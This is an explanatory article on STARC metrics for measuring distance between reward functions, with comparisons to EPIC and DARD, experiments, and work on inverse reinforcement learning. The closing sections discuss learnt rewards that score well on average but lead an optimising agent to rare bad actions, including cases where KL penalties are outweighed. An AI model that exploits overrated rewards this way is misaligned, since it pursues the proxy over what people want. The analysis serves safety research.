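The proof of soundness bounds how much errors on single steps can add up over a whole policy. If two standardised rewards differ by at most ε on every step, their values for any policy differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when γ = 0.9. The learnt reward can then undervalue the better policy and overvalue the worse one by up to 10ε each, so switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the learnt reward lowers the value under the standardised true reward by at most 20ε.

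That loss is in standardised units, and converting it back to a share of the true range introduces another constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that max J − min J is itself a norm on canonicalised rewards. Any two norms on a finite list of numbers differ by at most constant factors, so the size n(c(R₁)) is at most a fixed multiple of the range of J₁. In the three-action task, this argument gives U ≈ 1.63, somewhat looser than the best value of 1.15.

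Completeness is easier to see geometrically. As in the proof of the policy-ordering theorem, J is linear in a policy's visit counts. In the three-action task, the visit counts of all policies form a triangle whose corners are the three actions and whose other points are mixtures of them. Each reward function has parallel contour lines across the triangle, along which J is constant. Under (2, 0, 1), one contour runs from the a₃ corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, which is the even mix of a₁ and a₂. The contours of R₁ cross this line at 60°, so changing the policy along it can lower J₁ from 15 to 0 without changing J₂.

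The same thing happens in larger tasks, where the visit counts fill a solid region that contains a ball of some diameter. If the contours of J₁ and J₂ meet at an angle θ, there are two policies at opposite ends of the ball that have equal values under J₂. Their values under J₁ differ by an amount proportional to the diameter times sin θ. So a large angle always produces some pair of policies with substantial regret.

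The angle between the contours is related to the STARC distance through canonicalisation. Skalse shows that projecting a reward function onto the directions in which visit counts can vary is a canonicalisation, and that the angle between two such projections equals the angle between the contours. Other canonicalisations can change this angle. For example, under VAL with the policy that always takes a₃, the angle between R₁ and (2, 0, 1) is 72° instead of 60°. But an invertible linear map relates these canonicalisations to the projection, and such a map can shrink angles only by a bounded factor, so the lower bound still holds with a different constant.

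### Uniqueness and its limits

If two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, they agree up to constant factors, which is called bilipschitz equivalence. Completeness of d₁ gives L₁·d₁ ≤ regret, and soundness of d₂ gives regret ≤ U₂·d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)·d₂. Swapping the roles of d₁ and d₂ gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC metrics are "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure distances between rewards, and that nobody should expect to improve on them significantly.

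The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because the constants depend on the environment and can be very large. For example, a task might start in state X once in 1,000 times and otherwise in state Y, with either of two actions, a₁ or a₂, ending it. The true reward is 1 for a₁ in X and 0 for everything else. The learnt reward is the same except that it also gives 0.002 for a₂ in Y. With VAL, the uniform policy and L2 norms, the two rewards are only 0.002 apart. But under the learnt reward, always taking a₂ earns about 0.002 on average and always taking a₁ earns 0.001, so switching from a₁ to a₂ looks like an improvement even though it loses all the true reward. The worst-case regret is 1, so U is at least 500 here, and it grows without limit as X becomes rarer. Someone who doesn't know U therefore can't conclude from a small distance that the learnt reward is safe to use.

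Another member of the family, in which both n and m use the range max J − min J, does much better, with U = 1 in every environment. To see why, let D be the difference between the two standardised J functions. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the learnt reward, the true standardised loss from moving from π₁ to π₂ is at most D(π₁) − D(π₂). This can't exceed the range of D, which is the distance between the rewards. By this measure the two rewards in the example are 1.33 apart, more than 600 times as far as before. The drawback is the computation needed to find the best and worst policies for each range. Avoiding that kind of optimisation was one of the reasons for comparing rewards directly.

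The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. One can still estimate the metrics in continuous environments, but the proofs don't carry over because they rely on norms being equivalent. The example suggests that the result itself may also fail there, since with infinitely many possible starting states, some must be arbitrarily rare, and then no finite U works for the L2 version.

Worst-case regret is also a strict standard. In the example, an agent that fully optimises the learnt reward takes a₁ in X and a₂ in Y, and loses nothing. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also lead a perfect optimiser to the same action, although they are a distance of 1 apart. Skalse writes in a 2025 summary of the paper that the distance is small if and only if optimising either reward leads to similar outcomes. Only half of this holds if optimising means finding the best policy. A small enough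 distance does limit the loss, but a large one shows only that some change of policy would lose much of the true reward without lowering the learnt reward. Whether training would ever make that change depends on the algorithm and on where it starts. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics.

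## How the metrics perform and what they have been used for

STARC had two predecessors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). Like STARC, both standardise two reward functions before comparing them, but they remove only scaling and potential shaping, not S′-redistribution.

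### EPIC and DARD

EPIC canonicalises a reward function with the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. The transition function τ doesn't appear. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards over random steps, so it runs from 0 to 1.

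When each action in the three-action task is equally likely, the formula subtracts the mean reward, as VAL does under the uniform policy. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a correlation of 0.5 and an EPIC distance of 0.5, which is half their STARC distance with L2 norms. The task has only one state, which leaves nothing to redistribute, so the two methods can differ only in tasks where the next state varies.

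The EPIC distance can be large even between two rewards that order policies identically under every τ. Skalse and colleagues give an example much like the earlier pair of such rewards. There are two states, s₁ and s₂. R₁ is 1 when action a₁ in s₁ leads back to s₁ and a smaller amount ε when it leads to s₂. R₂ swaps these two values, and both rewards are zero for all other transitions. All STARC distances between R₁ and R₂ are zero because the two rewards order policies identically. With ε = 0.1, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance is about 0.70, almost the same as for two uncorrelated rewards (0.71).

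The opposite error, a small distance despite high regret, is more dangerous. Suppose that every step leads to state A or state B with equal chance, whatever the agent does. The true reward is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the learnt reward is the reverse, so the EPIC distance and the worst-case regret are both 1. If both rewards are raised by 10 on every step that ends in A and lowered by 10 on every step that ends in B, the changes average to zero, so every policy keeps its value and the regret is still 1. But the shared changes raise the correlation between the rewards from −1 to 0.995, which reduces the EPIC distance to 0.05. Using 100 instead of 10 would reduce it to 0.005. Because the distance can keep shrinking while the regret stays at 1, no constant U can turn it into a bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is unsound in this way for every choice of τ and μ₀.

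EPIC does have a regret bound of its own. Gleave and colleagues proved one for optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues extend it to any pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁):

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · L₂(R₁) · D(R₁, R₂),

where D is the EPIC distance and L₂(R₁) is the size of the true reward as a list of numbers. In the example, replacing 10 with 100 makes the reward about ten times as large and the distance a tenth as large, so the bound hardly moves. It remains true but gives no warning that the agent could lose everything at stake. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with the range of J₁, and for judging a reward in a known environment this seems right.

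EPIC's bound has the advantage that one constant U works for every τ and μ₀. If a₁ always led to A and a₂ always led to B, the true reward in the example would be 11 for a₁ and −10 for a₂, the learnt reward would be 10 and −9, and the two would order all policies identically. The shared component that EPIC picks up would be decisive in that environment, though it is irrelevant in the original one, so someone who doesn't know where an agent will operate may have reason to count it. The advice to compute STARC metrics with the dynamics of the agent's environment helps only if that environment can be sampled.

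DARD draws next states from τ during canonicalisation, but this doesn't remove S′-redistribution. In the example where A and B are equally likely, DARD's formula matches EPIC's if the user's distributions are uniform, so its distance also falls to 0.05 while the regret stays at 1. DARD is therefore unsound too. On soundness, Skalse and colleagues say only that Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD. To prove that DARD isn't complete, they use three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle. Two rewards that are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones can have a positive DARD distance, although every policy is worth zero under both.

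### A test on random tasks

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 192 randomly generated tasks, each with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. For each task they drew 16 pairs of random reward functions. Two random rewards are almost always far apart, so the researchers moved from the first to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 pairs at a wide range of distances.

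For each pair of rewards, they calculated how much an agent would lose by following the best policy for one reward when the other was the true one, as a share of the possible range. They did this in both directions and averaged the results. The table shows how well some of the distances correlated with this loss. VALPotential is a version of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution. The last column leaves out distances that skip the normalisation step, all of which did badly.

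| Canonicalisation | L2 norms | L1 norms | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

With L2 norms, which EPIC and DARD use in their original forms, VAL clearly outperforms both. The gap is much smaller when each method uses its best norms. DARD's best version slightly outperforms VAL with L2, and the highest score belongs to VALPotential, which isn't a STARC metric. The best versions of EPIC, DARD and VALPotential all weight steps by their probability under τ. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting may have some of the same effect as removing redistribution, because it discards the rewards of impossible steps. VAL stands out more for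 never performing very badly once the rewards are normalised.

The way the tasks were built probably widened the gap. Each action could lead to only about 5 of the 32 states, but the random rewards assigned a separate number to each of the 32. So roughly five in six of the numbers in a reward function were for transitions that practically never happen, and unweighted EPIC counts them all. A reward function written by a person, or learnt by a network that generalises across states, would usually be more regular than these random ones.

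The introduction to the STARC paper describes the experimental results as correlations with worst-case regret, but the loss in the experiment involves only optimal policies. For (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), this loss would be zero, because a₁ is the best action under both, while the worst-case regret is 0.75. This difference arguably makes the correlations more useful. The theorems already guarantee a link with worst-case regret, up to constants that may be poor, and the experiment suggests that STARC distances also predict what happens when an agent fully optimises the wrong reward.

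### A test in a continuous environment

The other experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. They compared the original reward with four others, using L2 norms and VAL.

| Reward compared with the original | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
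| Original with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Original with a second, less important target | small | 1.26 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the original | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly but are far from the true distances. For example, the estimated distance between the original reward and an equivalent one is 0.90 rather than 0. Skalse and colleagues say the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This can't fully explain the errors, because the estimate for the negative reward is too small. Independent errors in the two standardised rewards would explain both the overestimates and the underestimate, because they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and so pull every distance towards √2 ≈ 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards.

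Estimates this noisy can still be used to rank candidate rewards if the noise affects them about equally, but not to show that a learnt reward is close enough to the true one to be safe. The experiment also doesn't show whether STARC improves on EPIC here, because it didn't include EPIC and because redistribution affects only impossible steps in a deterministic environment like Reacher.

### The cost of value functions

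*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls VAL's reliance on value functions "somewhat contradictory" because comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid training a policy, yet calculating a value function exactly can take about as much work as finding an optimal policy by a standard method.

Skalse and colleagues argue that sampling is enough to estimate the metrics. One picks any policy, such as acting at random, and trains a neural network to predict V, the policy's total reward from each state. Sampling the results of each action then gives estimates of the averages in VAL, and sampling random steps gives estimates of the norms. This should be easier than training an agent, because the policy never changes and the same recordings of its behaviour can be used for every reward function being compared. However, each reward function still needs its own V, and the Reacher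 results show how inaccurate the estimates can be.

EPIC's averages take little computation, but they require rewards for steps between randomly chosen states, many of which may be impossible. In a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 steps from one square to another, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. If the reward function comes from recorded behaviour, its values on the other steps may be undefined or arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues designed DARD partly to reduce this problem, but it remains sensitive to steps missing from the sample. In the transition-sparsity paper, Clement Nyanhongo, Bruno Miranda Henrique and Eugene Santos propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which adds further averages to the canonicalisation to make it less sensitive to uneven samples. In their tests, SRRD was better than the earlier distances at identifying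 when two rewards came from the same agent.

### Reward distance and training results

A low distance is sometimes taken as a sign that a reward will train a good agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested this for EPIC. It studied systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The researchers ran four such systems on ten robot-arm tasks and four simpler movement tasks, and measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward supplied with the task.

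On the robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards were at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the generated rewards, distance barely predicted how well the trained agents scored. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks, although it ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 on individual tasks. The rewards did not generally get closer to the reference from one round to the next.

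The study didn't test STARC distances, so it doesn't show that they would predict scores equally badly. The researchers sampled steps only from an agent that was already competent, and a different sample or distance might have done better. But there is reason to expect some of the same result with STARC, because potential shaping can make a task much easier to learn while the shaped reward stays at STARC distance zero from the original. Two rewards at distance zero may therefore produce very different agents after the same amount of training. STARC's guarantee concerns worst-case regret and doesn't cover whether an algorithm will find a good policy in the time available.

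A small distance from a reference reward is also useful only if the reference is good. In the same study, 9 of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, yet two of the researchers, acting as raters, judged all nine to be moving unnaturally. The raters were not independent, but simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place also scored about as well. A STARC distance of zero from such a reference would not show that a learned reward is good. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises against relying on any single method of evaluation, and lists training an agent and inspecting the reward itself as alternatives to distances.

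### Errors from a wrong model of behaviour

STARC has had a clearer use in theory. The results on demonstrations assume that the algorithm has the right model of how the expert behaves, and no model of human behaviour is exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, published at ICLR in 2024, Skalse and Abate used a STARC metric to measure how much an error in this model can distort the learnt reward. Their 2023 AAAI paper could establish only whether the learnt reward had the right policy ordering, without distinguishing small errors from large ones. A journal version of the work appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

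Suppose the expert behaves according to g, while the algorithm assumes f. With unlimited data, the algorithm returns some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. f is ε-robust to g if R′ is always within ε of R*. (The full definition also requires that the expert never behaves in a way that f rules out, and that the error stays within ε when f is correct.) For the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when the expert acts as f would predict for some reward within ε of R*. This condition is hard to check for a real person, so they also study particular ways f can be wrong.

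A wrong β does no harm, because it changes only the scale of the learnt reward. But if potential shaping doesn't change a model's output, and the model uses the discount rate γ₁ when the expert uses γ₂, it isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the two rates are. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE experts, whichever discount rate the distance uses, as long as some action affects what happens next.

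On the halved scale used here, the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, which slightly overstates the angle of 60°.

A person who discounts at 0.9 and has no preference between states A and B moves between them at random. An algorithm that assumes a rate of 0.95 will accept any reward that consists only of shaping at that rate, because such a reward implies the same random behaviour. If the potential is 0 at A and 10 at B, every step earns 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is harmless shaping at the true rate, 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), plus 0.05Φ(s′), a bonus of 0.5 for every step that ends in B. An agent that plans at 0.9 would therefore go to B and stay there, for a total discounted gain of 5 that has no value to the person. If the assumed rate were 0.901, a potential of 500 at B would have the same effect. The same problem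 can arise when the person prefers A, because a large enough potential at B would outweigh that preference.

Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for wrong transition probabilities. If a model isn't affected by S′-redistribution and assumes τ₁ when the truth is τ₂, it isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however small the difference between τ₁ and τ₂. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, but the algorithm assumes the odds are 51 to 49. Rewards of 49 and −51 average to zero under the assumed odds, so they fit someone who is indifferent to the action. Under the true odds they average −1. Multiplying both rewards by 100 leaves the first average at zero but changes the second to −100. The same ambiguity makes a learnt reward unreliable in a new environment, but here the error arises because the algorithm assumed the wrong transition probabilities for the original environment.

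Both theorems concern errors that the data allow, which an algorithm need not make. One that preferred small rewards would correctly return zero in these examples. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, but point out that the true reward must not be among them. The theorems therefore show that the data and the model alone cannot guarantee an accurate result, but they don't show that errors of this size are typical.

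Their result on small errors in the observed policy looks even worse. For any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost identical policies. In the three-action task with β = 1, the rewards (0.002, 0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0.002) have opposite policy orderings, but the probabilities they produce differ by less than 0.001, so a slight error in the observations could reverse the learnt ordering.

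This result depends on STARC normalising every reward, which makes reversing a faint preference count as much as reversing a strong one. If the expert's preferences were known to have a minimum strength, sufficiently accurate observations would rule out such reversals in a finite task. That would not help if the algorithm assumed the wrong discount rate or transition probabilities, because it can then learn the wrong reward even with a perfect record of the policy. Skalse and Abate advise caution when using IRL to find out what someone wants. They suggest checking the learnt rewards, combining demonstrations with other data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward.

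### Low training error and high regret

A learnt reward can also lead to a poor policy when the model of the data is correct. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), which Abate wrote with Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang, Skalse and others, examines rewards that are accurate on average over the training data. The paper proves that, for any given data distribution that covers every action in every state, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, the guarantee fails under some realistic distributions.

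In the three-action task, for example, suppose a₃ makes up 1 per cent of the data and the learnt reward is (2, 1, 2.1) instead of (2, 1, 0). The average error is 0.01 × 2.1 = 0.021, about 1 per cent of the range of true rewards, so the learnt reward would do very well in a test on fresh data from the same source. But an agent trained on it always takes a₃, the worst action. Ruling this out would require an average error below 0.02, or below 0.002 if a₃ made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The more ways there are to behave badly, the rarer some of them must be in the data, and an agent that searches for high reward is likely to find the ones that the learnt reward overrates.

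A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, including when training language models from human feedback. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures can still occur. If the reference policy takes a₃ once in 100,000 steps, the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for always taking it is about 11.5 per step, before any weighting. A learnt reward of 1,000 for a₃ outweighs this penalty, but adds only 0.01 to the average error if a₃ is equally rare in the data.

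The STARC distance would reveal the mistake. With VAL under the uniform policy and L2 norms, (2, 1, 2.1) is 1.47 from (2, 1, 0), further than an unrelated reward would be, because the calculation gives a₃ the same weight as the other actions. But computing the distance requires the true reward for a₃, which the training data provide the least information about.
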